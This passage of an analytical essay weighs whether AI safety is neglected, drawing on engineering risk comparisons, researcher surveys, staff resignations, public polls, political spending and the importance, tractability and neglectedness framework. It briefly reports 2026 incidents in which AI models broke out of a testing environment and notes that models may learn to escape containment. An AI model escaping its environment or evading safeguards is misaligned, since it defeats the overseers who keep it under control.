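or one in a million. Now suppose there is also a one-in-a-thousand chance of some event that defeats all three at once. The total becomes about 0.001 + 0.000001, or roughly one in a thousand. The shared cause makes the system a thousand times more dangerous than the first calculation, and adding a fourth safeguard of the same kind would hardly help.

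Nuclear engineers use the term common-cause failure when one event disables several safeguards at once. At Fukushima in 2011, the plant had many backup generators, and one tsunami flooded nearly all of them. In the AI incidents of 2026, a fault in one contractor's testing environment similarly led to break-ins by models from Anthropic, Meta and Google. Unlike pumps and generators, an AI model can also search for a way around a safeguard, and the method it finds may work on the others. Robinson seems to see this problem. He told his interviewer that models may become better at leaving a closed environment than people are at keeping them in, and that at that point "we need it to want to do the right thing", which is not something airports have to depend on.

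### Rockets and the odds of disaster

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares compare AI companies with a wider set of institutions in *We Know What It Looks Like When a Problem Is Being Treated*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). American air traffic control handles more than 44,000 flights a day, with about one fatal accident a year over the past two decades. Investigators write reports of nearly 200 pages on single accidents. NASA requires the chance of a crewed launch killing its crew, who are volunteers, to be at most 1 in 270. Amodei has put the chance that something goes "really quite catastrophically wrong" for civilisation at 10 to 25 percent.

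NASA's limit is about 0.37 percent, so Amodei's figures are 27 to 68 times higher, and the people at risk include everyone alive. But engineers calculate launch risk from data on how often valves, engines and heat shields fail. Amodei's figures are a personal guess that covers all the ways AI might go badly, including misuse by governments and criminals, and the actions of every developer, so the comparison can't show how dangerous Anthropic's next model is. It does show that companies are building AI although nobody can produce an engineering estimate of its risk.

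Yudkowsky and Soares also discuss the Manhattan Project, where some scientists worried that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. The physicist Arthur Compton decided that he would stop if the chance was more than 3 in 1,000,000, though this figure comes from an interview he gave in 1959. The physicists understood nuclear reactions well enough to calculate whether the fire could spread, which AI researchers can't yet do for their own worst case.

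NASA's record makes it look less good in this comparison. When the physicist Richard Feynman helped investigate the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger, he found that some managers had put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000, while working engineers told him it was nearer 1 in 100. Two of the shuttles' 135 flights killed their crews, or about one in 68. An organisation with a formal process, skilled staff and an impressive risk estimate can therefore still deceive itself. If an AI company announced a one-in-a-million estimate, that would be a reason to ask how it got the number.

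Yudkowsky and Soares concede in a footnote that air travel may even be too safe. Looser rules would make flights cheaper and persuade some people to fly instead of drive, which is more dangerous, so total deaths might fall. Releasing an AI model more slowly can also lead to deaths if the model would have helped doctors or drug researchers. But Yudkowsky and Soares don't think copying airlines would be enough, because in their view nobody can build superhuman AI safely with current methods, "no matter how cautious and rigorous" they are. Robinson uses similar comparisons, but he wants AI companies to work more like nuclear plants, while Yudkowsky and Soares want the companies to stop.

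### Why safety culture usually follows disasters

A safety culture is the shared habits that lead an organisation to put care before speed even when no rule forces it to. David Manheim, who studies large-scale risks, traces how other industries acquired one in *Building a Culture of Safety for AI* (2023). His main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Investigators found technical faults and operators' errors, but also a culture that had allowed both. Public pressure then forced the industry to reform. Care costs money every day, but managers, regulators and voters can't see its benefit until an accident shows them the harm that carelessness does.

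American nuclear companies set up an institute that same year to inspect one another's plants. The two worst accidents in the industry's history, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011, still followed. Neither plant was American, and both had different operators and regulators, so the accidents seem to show that a safety culture spreads poorly between countries rather than that the American reforms failed. That is discouraging for AI, because companies in several countries build similar models and any one of them could cause a serious accident.

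Three Mile Island is also a reason for some hope, because it changed the nuclear industry without causing any immediate deaths. The break-ins of 2026 may turn out to be similar, since they made companies pause training, move staff to security and publish more about their models' failures. But an independent presidential commission also investigated Three Mile Island, and it could question everyone involved. The fullest public account of the Hugging Face incident so far is OpenAI's own report, although METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI models, agreed to assess the models' behaviour separately.

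Manheim recommends that AI companies look for risks before a catastrophe happens, using formal risk analysis, red teams and audits, and that their leaders commit to safety over profit. He expects this to be difficult because researchers disagree about which AI risks matter most and the field has few standard safety practices to enforce. He thinks audits work best in organisations that already care about safety, because others will try to satisfy the auditor with as little change as possible. Even in those organisations, an audit can show the public that the company lacks a safety culture.

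## Weighing what AI researchers, employees and the public say

Outsiders can't observe a company's safety culture directly, so much of what they know about it comes from people's descriptions. In 2026, researchers answered surveys, employees resigned in public, and pollsters asked voters whether AI might end humanity. Researchers, employees and voters know different things. An engineer at OpenAI may know whether the alignment team gets its chips, but is no better placed than a professor to judge how society should divide its research money. Most voters know little about either question, yet their poll answers affect what lawmakers do.

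### What researchers want society to prioritise

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed people who publish at leading machine learning venues four times since 2016. In one question, respondents rate how much society should prioritise AI safety research compared with now, on a five-step scale from "much less" to "much more". This comes close to measuring whether they think safety is neglected. AI Impacts defines AI safety research as work that aims mainly to reduce the risks of AI systems, not to make them more capable.

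| Survey | Whom AI Impacts invited | Answers analysed | Response rate | Want safety prioritised more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Authors at two conferences | 352 | 21% | 47% |
| 2022 | Authors at the same two | 738 | 17% | 69% |
| 2023 | Authors at six venues | 2,778 | 15% | 70% |
| December 2024 | Authors at six venues | 1,580 | 10% | 72% |

AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists the sample sizes. The Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives the details of the last survey, which AI Impacts published only in September 2026. Sources differ slightly on the 2016 share, which AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* puts at 49 percent.

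Almost all of the increase came early. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports that in a separate survey in late 2019, three years before ChatGPT, 68 percent of machine learning researchers wanted safety prioritised more. That survey used different wording, describing safety as making AI systems "more robust, more trustworthy", and better at doing what their operators intend, which many engineers would regard as ordinary good work.

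The share of researchers asking for more safety research has stayed near 70 percent ever since, while safety's share of the papers at the three leading conferences rose from 0.3 percent in 2019 to 4.2 percent in 2024. A researcher who asked for more in both years was therefore asking for an increase from a much higher level the second time.

The flat line may also mean that "more" is an easy answer. Hardly anyone opposes safety, and AI Impacts doesn't ask what should get less money or attention. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the first survey, which included a question that asked for a comparison. Respondents read an excerpt from Stuart Russell's argument that a highly advanced AI system could be dangerous if its goals were slightly wrong. About 70 percent agreed that he had identified a problem of at least moderate importance. Only about 8 percent thought that working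 on it at the time was more valuable than working on other problems in AI, and 63 percent thought it was less valuable. Many of them seem to have believed that the problem was real but could wait.

Researchers can also want more safety research without wanting AI development to slow down. Portfolio reports that in the 2024 survey, 34 percent of researchers would be most optimistic if AI developed faster over the next five years, 29 percent preferred the current pace and 34 percent a slower one. Since 72 percent wanted more safety research and only 34 percent a slower pace, at least 38 percent must have wanted more safety research but not a slowdown. But support for a "much slower" pace rose from 5 to 9 percent in a year.

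It's also unclear which kind of safety research the respondents had in mind. When AI Impacts asked them about the next thirty years, 83 percent were substantially or extremely concerned that AI would make false information such as deepfakes easier to spread, and 46 percent were that concerned about a powerful AI with badly set goals. Researchers who want more work on detecting fake videos would give the same answer to the priority question as those who want more work on controlling superhuman systems. The 72 percent is therefore good evidence of support for safety research in the broad sense, but much weaker evidence of support for it in the narrow sense.

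### The extinction estimates

Newspapers much more often quote another result from these AI Impacts surveys, the chance respondents give that future AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer in December 2024 was 10 percent, up from 5 percent a year earlier, and the average was about 18 percent. Across three versions of the question, 51 percent of respondents put the chance at 10 percent or more.

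These numbers matter to the need claim because a problem with a one-in-ten chance of ending or crippling humanity would justify a great deal of research. But nobody can check them against past events, and researchers' forecasts depend heavily on the wording of the question. In the same survey, the estimated date by which machines would have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people was 2042. When AI Impacts asked instead about automating every occupation, which is nearly the same event, the date was 2098.

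Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* makes a different objection to the 2023 survey, that asking about extinction in this way lends support to the idea. It also reports critics' view that speculation about the far future draws attention from discrimination, privacy and labour rights. Some evidence suggests that the question shapes the answer. Portfolio cites a survey in which more than 4,000 AI researchers could name their main worry in their own words, and only 3 percent named an existential risk. The two results are compatible, since someone can put the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent and still worry more from day to day about misinformation. But they do suggest that most researchers will concede a risk of catastrophe when asked and seldom bring it up themselves.

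### Who answers, and who doesn't

AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses for its last survey and got 2,052 replies, some of them from people it had invited by mistake. The other 90 percent could hold different views, and simple arithmetic shows how different they would have to be. If a tenth of researchers responded and 72 percent of those want more priority for safety, then a majority of all researchers wants it as long as the share x among the rest satisfies

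0.1 × 72 + 0.9 × x > 50

which gives x > 47.6. The majority would vanish only if the people who didn't reply were about 24 points less favourable than those who did.

AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives several reasons to doubt that the gap is so large. The 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so concern about risk couldn't have been most people's reason for taking part. Respondents were paid, and about 95 percent of those who answered one question reached the end. Grace found that respondents who had thought little or very little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median estimate of 5 percent for extinction or something like it, the same as for all respondents.

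People who work on AI safety probably did reply more often, but only 10.3 percent of respondents in 2023 called the subject a particular interest. Even if all of them wanted more priority for safety, removing them would lower that year's figure only from 70 to about 67 percent. Most of the other known biases also look small. Women replied at about two-thirds of the normal rate and gave less extreme forecasts, but they make up only about a tenth of those invited.

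The survey probably underrepresents the staff of frontier developers, who know most about the newest models, because their companies publish less and less at the venues from which AI Impacts takes its names. The answers are also old, since AI Impacts collected them about nineteen months before the Hugging Face break-in. A newer poll by the publication Cybernews found in October 2026 that almost 40 percent of AI researchers wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. But only 103 people took part, which gives a margin of error of nearly 10 points, so the result is compatible with no change since 2024.

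Researchers' general expertise may count for less on this question than it seems to. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey of 111 AI experts, many of whom were highly skilled in machine learning but had little exposure to basic AI safety concepts. Only about a fifth had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all have reason to gain resources and avoid being switched off. The least worried experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. Learning the arguments may make people worry, or worried people may look for the arguments, and a survey taken at one moment can't separate these explanations.

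### What employees say when they leave

Employees can report things that surveys of conference authors would not reveal. When Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, he complained of a shortage of computing power that he had seen for himself. He joined Anthropic the same month to continue the same kind of research. Working for a rival means he is not a neutral critic of OpenAI, but the move also suggests that he objected to one company's priorities rather than to building frontier models. His testimony is therefore unusually useful for comparing developers.

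In June 2024, 13 people published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, and the other two were a current and a former Google DeepMind employee. They argued that AI companies have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight and that broad confidentiality agreements stop staff from speaking about the risks. They asked companies to drop agreements that forbid criticism over risks, to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent body, and not to punish people who go public after those routes fail.

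The letter reports no particular safety failure, so it isn't direct evidence of neglect. The list of signatories may be its most informative part, because all four who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously. Weeks earlier, journalists had revealed that OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it and threatened to cancel shares they had already earned if they refused. Sam Altman apologised and the company dropped the practice. Before those reports, anyone who judged the level of concern by counting former staff's critical statements would have underestimated it, with no way of knowing. OpenAI has since published a whistleblower policy.

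Jacob Coxon's resignation on September 8, 2026 reached far more people. Coxon, 27, had worked on pretraining for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He left the industry, writing on X that both companies were "gambling with our lives". As Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon called their safety work inadequate to the pressure it was under, not fake. In his account, researchers see the hazards but carry on because they expect a competitor to go faster if they stop. He told NPR that systems were getting much faster while "we don't yet know how to safely control them" (WVIA, *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down*, 2026).

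Leike had asked for more resources for his own team, as almost any department head might. Coxon worked on capabilities, so he was giving up a career in the work he wanted to slow. The same is true of Robert O'Callahan, who resigned from Google a few weeks later because his team was designing chips to make AI faster and cheaper. That makes their sincerity easier to believe, though it doesn't make them experts on alignment, which was other people's job.

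### People who stay

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. He wrote that Anthropic was trying its best, but that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and that the company was not clearly on track to have one.

The 10 percent in Hubinger's reply is a personal guess, and working at Anthropic gives him no way to measure it. The summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) also misreports the estimate, giving the period as "this decade", which ends years before the one Hubinger named. It seems to confuse his estimate with Coxon's warning. His statement that there is no plan is much stronger evidence, because he is one of the people who would have to write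 the plan and the admission embarrasses his employer. The AI Safety Index's reviewers had also looked for such a plan from outside and found none.

Coxon made a third kind of claim, that the people who build AI sincerely think it might wipe out humanity before 2030. This is a report of colleagues' opinions, and nobody has tested it with a proper survey of AI developers' staff. The available statements from current and former staff are a poor substitute, because people who leave aren't typical and people who stay may not speak freely.

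Public statements by current or former employees can give a misleading picture of how many people at a company are worried. Suppose 300 of a company's 1,000 employees, or 30 percent, are seriously worried about safety. In one year 30 of the worried employees leave, and 15 of them explain why in public. Another 35 people leave for better pay or a different city, and one of them comments publicly on safety. Someone who listened only to leavers would hear 15 worried people out of 16 and conclude that 94 percent of the company is alarmed. Among those who stay, suppose that only 3 of the 270 worried employees speak publicly, because the rest fear for their jobs or friendships, and that 13 of the 665 contented ones do. Someone who listened only to current staff would hear 3 worried people out of 16 and conclude that 19 percent of the company is alarmed.

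Real companies seem to have both problems. Mowshowitz writes on his blog, thezvi, that companies discourage current staff from discussing existential risk, mostly through cultural pressure and sometimes by withholding permission, especially at Anthropic. He takes this as evidence against the theory that talk of doom is marketing, because a company that wanted to spread the message wouldn't silence the people most eager to deliver it. Hubinger's post shows that a senior person at Anthropic can speak, but it's harder to say whether a junior engineer could have written the same thing.

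Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, recorded 22 video interviews with people who work or have worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. It had published 12 when SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* described them. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared the odds of extinction to a coin toss. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put them at no less than 10 percent and said he would leave if he didn't think his work lowered the risk. Mary Phuong, also of Google DeepMind, told viewers to be suspicious of her because the company pays her. Palisade admits that the sample isn't representative. It approached people through its own contacts, those with something to say were more likely to agree, and members of safety teams are overrepresented. Only one of the 12 had worked at Anthropic,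 and he had left.

Recruitment also skews employee opinion before anyone resigns. OpenAI and Anthropic both began with the stated mission of avoiding an AI catastrophe, and Hindustan Times' *How Would AI Actually Kill Us All?* notes that this attracted many employees who share that mission. Their staff's high level of worry therefore partly reflects who applied for the jobs. A sceptic might add that the atmosphere inside the companies reinforces this worry. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, writes that people at these companies, especially Anthropic, work with "a religious energy" that distorts their judgement of technical progress.

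Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, thinks that Coxon acted in good faith and that a substantial group at the frontier developers, though perhaps not a majority, agrees with him. Lambert considers complete extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing, but thinks AI-assisted attacks on infrastructure and biological risks are worth debating. He disagrees with Coxon mainly about recursive self-improvement, which he expects to run into human bottlenecks and the models' uneven abilities. He concedes that many insiders bet on AI early and have repeatedly been right, but argues that this doesn't guarantee their next forecast. His argument applies best to forecasts, and is no reason to doubt an insider who reports that a team didn't get its chips or that a plan doesn't exist.

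### Developers who build on other companies' models

Most people who put AI into products download or rent a frontier model that another company has trained, then build a tool around it, such as a medical assistant or a customer service tool. Their choices affect users directly, but arguments about whether safety is neglected rarely mention these developers.

*AI Safety in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (Gao, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studied what these developers worry about and what they do. The researchers interviewed 18 developers for about an hour each, then used the answers to design a survey that 86 others completed. They also compared the developers' concerns with 874 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms. This let them check the developers' own accounts, although the database misses failures that nobody noticed or reported.

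The developers worried about the data that goes into a model, the model's behavior, and people misusing or attacking it. They were generally well aware of these risks, but their safety practices fell short, especially early on, when they were preparing a project and choosing a model. Those practices were unsystematic and varied a great deal between developers. The developers mainly blamed a lack of concrete guidance. They also mentioned poor documentation of the models they used, gaps in their own knowledge, and a shortage of standard tests and ways to monitor a finished product.

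The sample is small and partly self-selected. Gao and colleagues contacted 667 users of Hugging Face, of whom 17 booked an interview and 13 attended. They found the other five interviewees through their own contacts. The survey respondents came from Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in studies, and nearly half had only one or two years of experience with deep learning. Yet the most likely bias would make developers seem more attentive to safety than they are. People who agree to an hour's interview about safety probably care about it more than average, and people describing their own work tend to mention the checks they believe they ought to make. If even this group gives little attention to safety when choosing models, other developers are unlikely to give it more.

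The study covers safety only in the broad sense, and the interviewers treated fears of superintelligence as outside its scope. It still matters for frontier developers because Amodei's "race to the top" relies partly on customers rewarding the more careful company. Customers can't do that if they don't compare models on safety before picking one, and companies now disclose less about their models, which makes comparing them harder. The developers in the study were worried but lacked instructions, so this kind of neglect can occur without indifference.

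### What the public fears

Our World in Data, a research group at Oxford, compared five surveys in November 2026 and found more Americans negative than positive about AI in every one, however the pollsters had phrased the question. Negative feelings about AI can come from lost jobs or higher electricity bills, so the comparison alone doesn't show that Americans want safety work.

Several polls in autumn 2026 covered something closer to that. The Associated Press and the research centre NORC asked about the speed of development, and Quinnipiac University asked about human survival. Public First, a London polling firm, surveyed 2,064 American adults for Politico from September 13 to 15, according to TheBlaze's *Poll* (2026). David Shor, a data analyst who works with Democrats, published further results that Mowshowitz reprinted.

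| Pollster | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, October | Speed of AI development | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
| Quinnipiac, September | Future AI threatening human survival | 73% somewhat or very concerned |
| Public First, September | Risk of AI destroying humanity | 63% moderate, significant or almost certain |
| Public First, September | Pausing development to reduce risks | 48% for a pause, 31% against, 22% don't know |
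| Shor, autumn | AI posing a threat to humanity's survival | 64% very or somewhat likely |

The wording of the questions explains much of the spread. Quinnipiac's number is the highest of the survival questions because being "somewhat concerned" about a threat takes less conviction than calling it likely. Mowshowitz also reprints news of a national poll in which nearly 8 in 10 Americans favoured slowing or stopping AI development, far more than the 48 percent who told Public First they wanted a pause. Slowing down is a milder demand than pausing, so a campaigner who quotes the larger number as support for a pause is misusing it.

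The timing may also have affected people's answers. Public First began its interviews five days after Coxon resigned and one day after Amodei's first essay on slowing down, while this danger was in the news.

Democrats and Republicans differ less on AI than on most American political questions. Shorouk News' *استطلاع*, an Arabic account of the AP-NORC poll, reports that about three quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans think AI is developing too fast. About 8 in 10 adults think it is highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, and a similar share say the same about protecting workers. In the Public First poll, 17 percent of Trump voters and the same share of Harris voters thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity.

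That last figure is hard to take at face value. A person who was almost certain that humanity faced destruction would presumably talk and vote about little else. A milder puzzle in the same poll is that 63 percent see at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity but 48 percent favour a pause, so at least 15 percent see the risk and don't favour a pause. Some of them may think that a pause wouldn't work or that China would overtake the United States. Others may have answered an odd question without much thought.

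### Worry is not the same as salience

Salience is how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues. To measure it, a poll has to make respondents compare issues. Asking only how worried they are isn't enough, because they can be very concerned about AI, crime, rent and the climate all at once.

Shor's polling ranked AI 22nd among 39 issues, about level with crime, even after Coxon's resignation. Shor found that AI's salience had risen as much in one week as in the whole previous year, so the ranking may well have changed since. But in that same autumn 64 percent called a threat to humanity's survival at least somewhat likely, so the low ranking suggests that the fear was widespread but weak.

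Politicians have reason to care more about where voters rank AI among other issues than about whether voters worry about it. A lawmaker risks little by ignoring something voters dislike but seldom think about, while companies that oppose a rule think about it every day. Voters' attention can also jump after a single event, roughly as Aschenbrenner predicted in 2023 when he compared AI to covid. Nate Soares, who used to struggle to get lawmakers' attention, told the magazine Intelligencer that after Coxon resigned, a meeting planned with one representative in Washington drew about six, who asked how much time they had and what they should do.

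Polls can therefore help measure the public's attention to AI safety, but they provide almost no evidence about whether companies do enough safety work. Most respondents have never seen a safety framework or a monitoring system. When 64 percent say that AI is developing too fast, they're judging from chatbots, their jobs and the news. They might be right, and lawmakers in a democracy should take account of their views either way, but the percentage isn't independent evidence that they are.

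### Money in the 2026 elections

Donating money takes more commitment than answering a poll. Curi (2026) reported in October, in *AI safety money floods into political races*, that AI safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million on the 2026 American elections, supporting both Democrats and Republicans who favour regulation. Some of the money came from researchers, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe of OpenAI and Aryan Bhatt of Redwood Research. The Guardrails Alliance, which tech workers support, raised $11.7 million through a related nonprofit and a super PAC, a committee that may spend without limit as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates.

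Donor-funded safety groups spend very roughly $190 million a year. Spread over the two-year election cycle, the $48 million comes to about an eighth of that a year, which is a lot for a cause that hardly figured in earlier elections. But it pays for campaigning, not for research such as interpretability experiments.

The best-known group on the other side is Leading the Future, a super PAC backed by technology executives and investors, which announced more than $100 million in commitments when it started in 2025. By mid-October 2026 it had supported more than 15 Democrats and more than 25 Republicans. It had over $31 million unspent at the end of June, and Curi writes that the groups favouring faster development spent less than their opponents had expected. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, cancelled a planned second donation of $25 million, partly because of a revolt among OpenAI's staff.

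These sums can't be compared fairly, because the $48 million was spent, the $100 million was promised, and the $31 million is what one group had left in the middle of the year. Dividing $100 million by $48 million therefore doesn't show that industry outspent safety by two to one. Leading the Future also disputes that it opposes safety. It says that any AI law needs 60 votes in the Senate, so anyone serious about safety should build a broad coalition.

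The safety side's $48 million is weak evidence of how many people care, since a few rich donors can supply most of such a total. It is also an imperfect measure of concern about AI, because much of it was given in response to the other side's spending. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency investment fund, told Curi that he began giving after he saw Leading the Future raise money. He didn't want a repeat of 2024, when the crypto industry's donations shaped most candidates' positions. Other donors gave similar reasons.

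## Deciding whether AI safety deserves more

The donors who paid for these campaigns had already decided that AI safety deserves more. Counts of staff, papers and dollars can't show whether they were right, because a problem may get little attention for a good reason. Almost two thirds of the world's ill health results from ageing in some way, yet only a few research institutes try to prevent ageing, according to 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*. One reason is that many scientists think ageing is very hard to stop. AI safety is underprioritised only if moving people or money to it would do more good than leaving them where they are.

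### The ranking formula

Effective altruists usually make this comparison by asking how important, tractable and neglected each problem is. According to the reference entry *ITN framework*, Holden Karnofsky developed the method around 2013, and in 2014 Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, turned it into the formula that 80,000 Hours uses.

| Term | What it asks | Units |
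|---|---|---|
| Importance | How much good would it do to solve the problem? | good done / percent of the problem solved |
| Tractability | How much of the problem would extra effort solve? | percent of the problem solved / percent increase in resources |
| Neglectedness | How much does one more person add to the effort? | percent increase in resources / extra person |

When someone multiplies the three terms, "percent of the problem solved" is on the bottom of the first and the top of the second, so it cancels. "Percent increase in resources" cancels in the same way, which leaves

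good done / extra person

or good done per extra dollar, if the resource is money. This is the marginal value, meaning the good that one more person or dollar would do, as distinct from the average good done so far.

With made-up numbers, suppose that solving 1 percent of a problem does 10 units of good and that a 1 percent increase in staff solves 0.05 percent of it. If 400 people work on the problem, one more is a 0.25 percent increase, so that person does 10 × 0.05 × 0.25 = 0.125 units of good. If 1,100 people work on it, one more is a 0.09 percent increase and does about 0.045 units.

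### What growth does to the value of one more person

The example kept tractability the same at 400 and 1,100 staff. That amounts to assuming that benefits grow with the logarithm of resources:

B = k × ln(R) + c

B is the benefit so far, R is the resources, and k and c are constants. The benefit of one more unit of resources is the slope of this curve, k/R, which halves whenever the field doubles. Every doubling therefore adds the same benefit, whether from 400 people to 800 or from 800 to 1,600.

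We might expect this because people tend to take the best opportunities first. Cotton-Barratt calls it a "law" only in the sense that Moore's law is one, as a good first approximation. If it holds, a field whose resources grow exponentially should make progress at a steady rate. The number of new drugs approved in the United States has indeed grown roughly linearly while spending on them grew exponentially, though diminishing returns may not be the whole explanation.

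By McAleese's counts, AI safety grew from 400 to 1,100 staff between 2022 and 2025. The marginal value of one more person would then have fallen to

(k / 1,100) / (k / 400) = 400 / 1,100 ≈ 0.36

or about 36 percent of what it was. The two halves of the field differ a lot. Technical research doubled, so a newcomer there would be worth half as much as in 2022. Policy and governance grew fivefold, so a newcomer would be worth a fifth as much, though part of that growth came from a looser definition of who counts.

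The fall would disappear if the stakes or the odds of success had risen 2.75-fold over the same period. Both may have risen. The median AI researcher's estimate of the chance of extinction or something similar doubled between 2023 and 2024, and today's models show misbehaviour that researchers can study. Nobody has a reliable way to quantify either change.

A fall to 36 percent is also small compared with the differences between problems. 80,000 Hours estimates annual spending at about $300 billion on global health and under $100 million on factory farming, a gap of more than 3,000-fold. Someone who thought in 2022 that AI safety was ten times better than the next best cause should still prefer it, but someone who thought it was twice as good should now reconsider.

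The logarithmic rule may not fit AI safety. Cotton-Barratt notes that returns may be higher than the rule predicts when a field is very young. Roland Wagner-Döbler found that the number of first-rate contributors grew with the logarithm of the total number of contributors in mature fields, but with its square root in new ones. If the benefits of AI safety research follow the square root, the marginal value fell only to √(400/1,100), or about 60 percent, of its earlier value.

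The rule can also fail because growth in a field can raise the marginal value of further work. *Against neglectedness* (2017) objects that the formula doesn't work for causes that do little good until they are nearly complete. Half a bridge carries no traffic, and the people who build the last span do more good than those who dug the first foundation, if their contributions can be separated. Alignment might be like this. If Yudkowsky is right that a capable system will find any gap in its safeguards, a method that closes nine gaps out of ten is worth very little, and a field of 1,100 people could be too small to be useful and still be worth expanding.

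### Objections to giving safety more

Some people accept that AI is dangerous but doubt that more research would help. Kwa (2022), in *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range*, argues that calling one problem a hundred times less tractable than another is a very strong claim. Anyone who makes it must believe that the other problem is unusually easy, that returns are far from logarithmic, or that nobody has a feasible plan for the hard one. For example, if each doubling of effort solved 0.1 percent of AI safety, solving all of it would take 1,000 doublings, but after 23 doublings the field would have grown from 1,100 staff to more than the world's population.

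A pessimist can still choose the third option, and Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence gives it some support. Bengio and colleagues concede that they don't know whether technical work can solve these problems in time, but they say there has been "comparatively little work" on many of them. The failure to solve them so far is therefore weak evidence that they can't be solved. If they can't be, as Yudkowsky and Soares believe is the case with current methods, money should go to stopping dangerous projects instead of to laboratory research. That would hardly justify cutting the field's budget.

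A different objection is that companies will pay for safety because it is profitable. Mills reports that President Trump and others point to the civil or criminal liability that companies face for unsafe products. Profit already motivates a lot of safety work. Anthropic keeps interpretability inside the business partly for its commercial value, and OpenAI didn't release a model that misled its users. But a company can't lose more than it owns. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion has a model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the company's own expected loss is only $1 billion, so even perfectly enforced liability would give it a tenth of the incentive it ought to have. Liability gives companies even less incentive to prevent extinction, since nobody would be left to sue.

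The profit motive should therefore lead companies to fund reliability and protection against everyday misuse better than research on losing control of AI. 80,000 Hours treats work by self-interested companies as "indirect effort" and lowers a problem's tractability score to allow for it, because businesses will already have tried many of the promising approaches. A donor who funds better chatbot filters is competing with OpenAI's product teams, while one who funds work on scheming is entering a subject with a few dozen conference papers.

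Safety work can also make AI more capable, as reinforcement learning from human feedback did, or be capabilities research under another name, a risk described in the safetywashing study. A regulator can't simply separate safety research from capabilities research. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), by the group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, expects most research to be a mixture of both. The best response is to fund work that gives developers little commercial advantage, such as tests for dangerous capabilities, or that addresses problems that get worse as models scale. The objection is still a good reason not to count every dollar labelled "safety" as a gain.

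If people exaggerate the extreme risks, the importance of AI safety is lower than they claim, and so is the whole product. 80,000 Hours scores each term on a scale where two points mean a factor of ten. Solving a problem gets 16 points for importance if it would reduce the risk of extinction by 10 percent, and 12 points if it would reduce it by 0.1 percent. A sceptic who accepts the lower figure therefore gives AI safety a hundredth of the importance, but that is still as much as curing cancer gets. The comparison with cancer partly reflects the weight given to future generations, and 80,000 Hours calls such trade-offs extremely uncertain. Even among people alive today, a 0.1 percent chance of extinction means about 8 million expected deaths.

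The weakness of this reply is that a tiny chance multiplied by an enormous loss can justify almost anything, and nobody can check the tiny chance. Forecasts of smaller events may help a little. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a panel of AI experts, skilled forecasters and members of the public who estimate the chance that AI directly kills more than a tenth of the world's population. They also forecast nearer events, such as financial losses from cybercrime, and their accuracy on those will give some idea of whose estimates of the larger risk to trust.

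Critics who worry about discrimination, privacy and labour rights argue that these present harms are the neglected ones. Bengio and colleagues answer that this is "not a question of either/or", because present and future risks often share mechanisms and solutions. Incident reporting and outside audits do help with both, but a grant for interpretability doesn't pay for anyone to check a hiring tool. Paper counts give the critics some support. Safety in the narrow sense has taken a fast-growing share of conference papers since 2019, while the share for responsible AI as a whole has stayed flat. The case that extreme risks are neglected has therefore weakened more than the same case for present harms.

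How broadly people define each problem can determine the result of this comparison. 80,000 Hours warns that carefully chosen narrow problems tend to look better than broad ones, as malaria does next to global health. Comparing research on scheming models with the whole of AI ethics would favour scheming for that reason alone. It would be fairer to compare it with something equally specific, such as bias in tenant-screening software.

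The last objection is that AI may soon do the research itself. *Preparing for the intelligence explosion*, from the research group Forethought, predicts perhaps a century's worth of technological progress in a decade once AI can meaningfully substitute for human researchers. If a model will be able to do a year of someone's work in an afternoon in 2028, doing that work by hand in 2026 gains very little. But this applies only to work that people could safely hand over, and Forethought's researchers themselves ask when waiting for aligned AI is a sensible strategy. Work on laws that take years to pass can't wait, and neither can learning how to tell whether an AI's safety research is honest, because people need that answer before they rely on the research.

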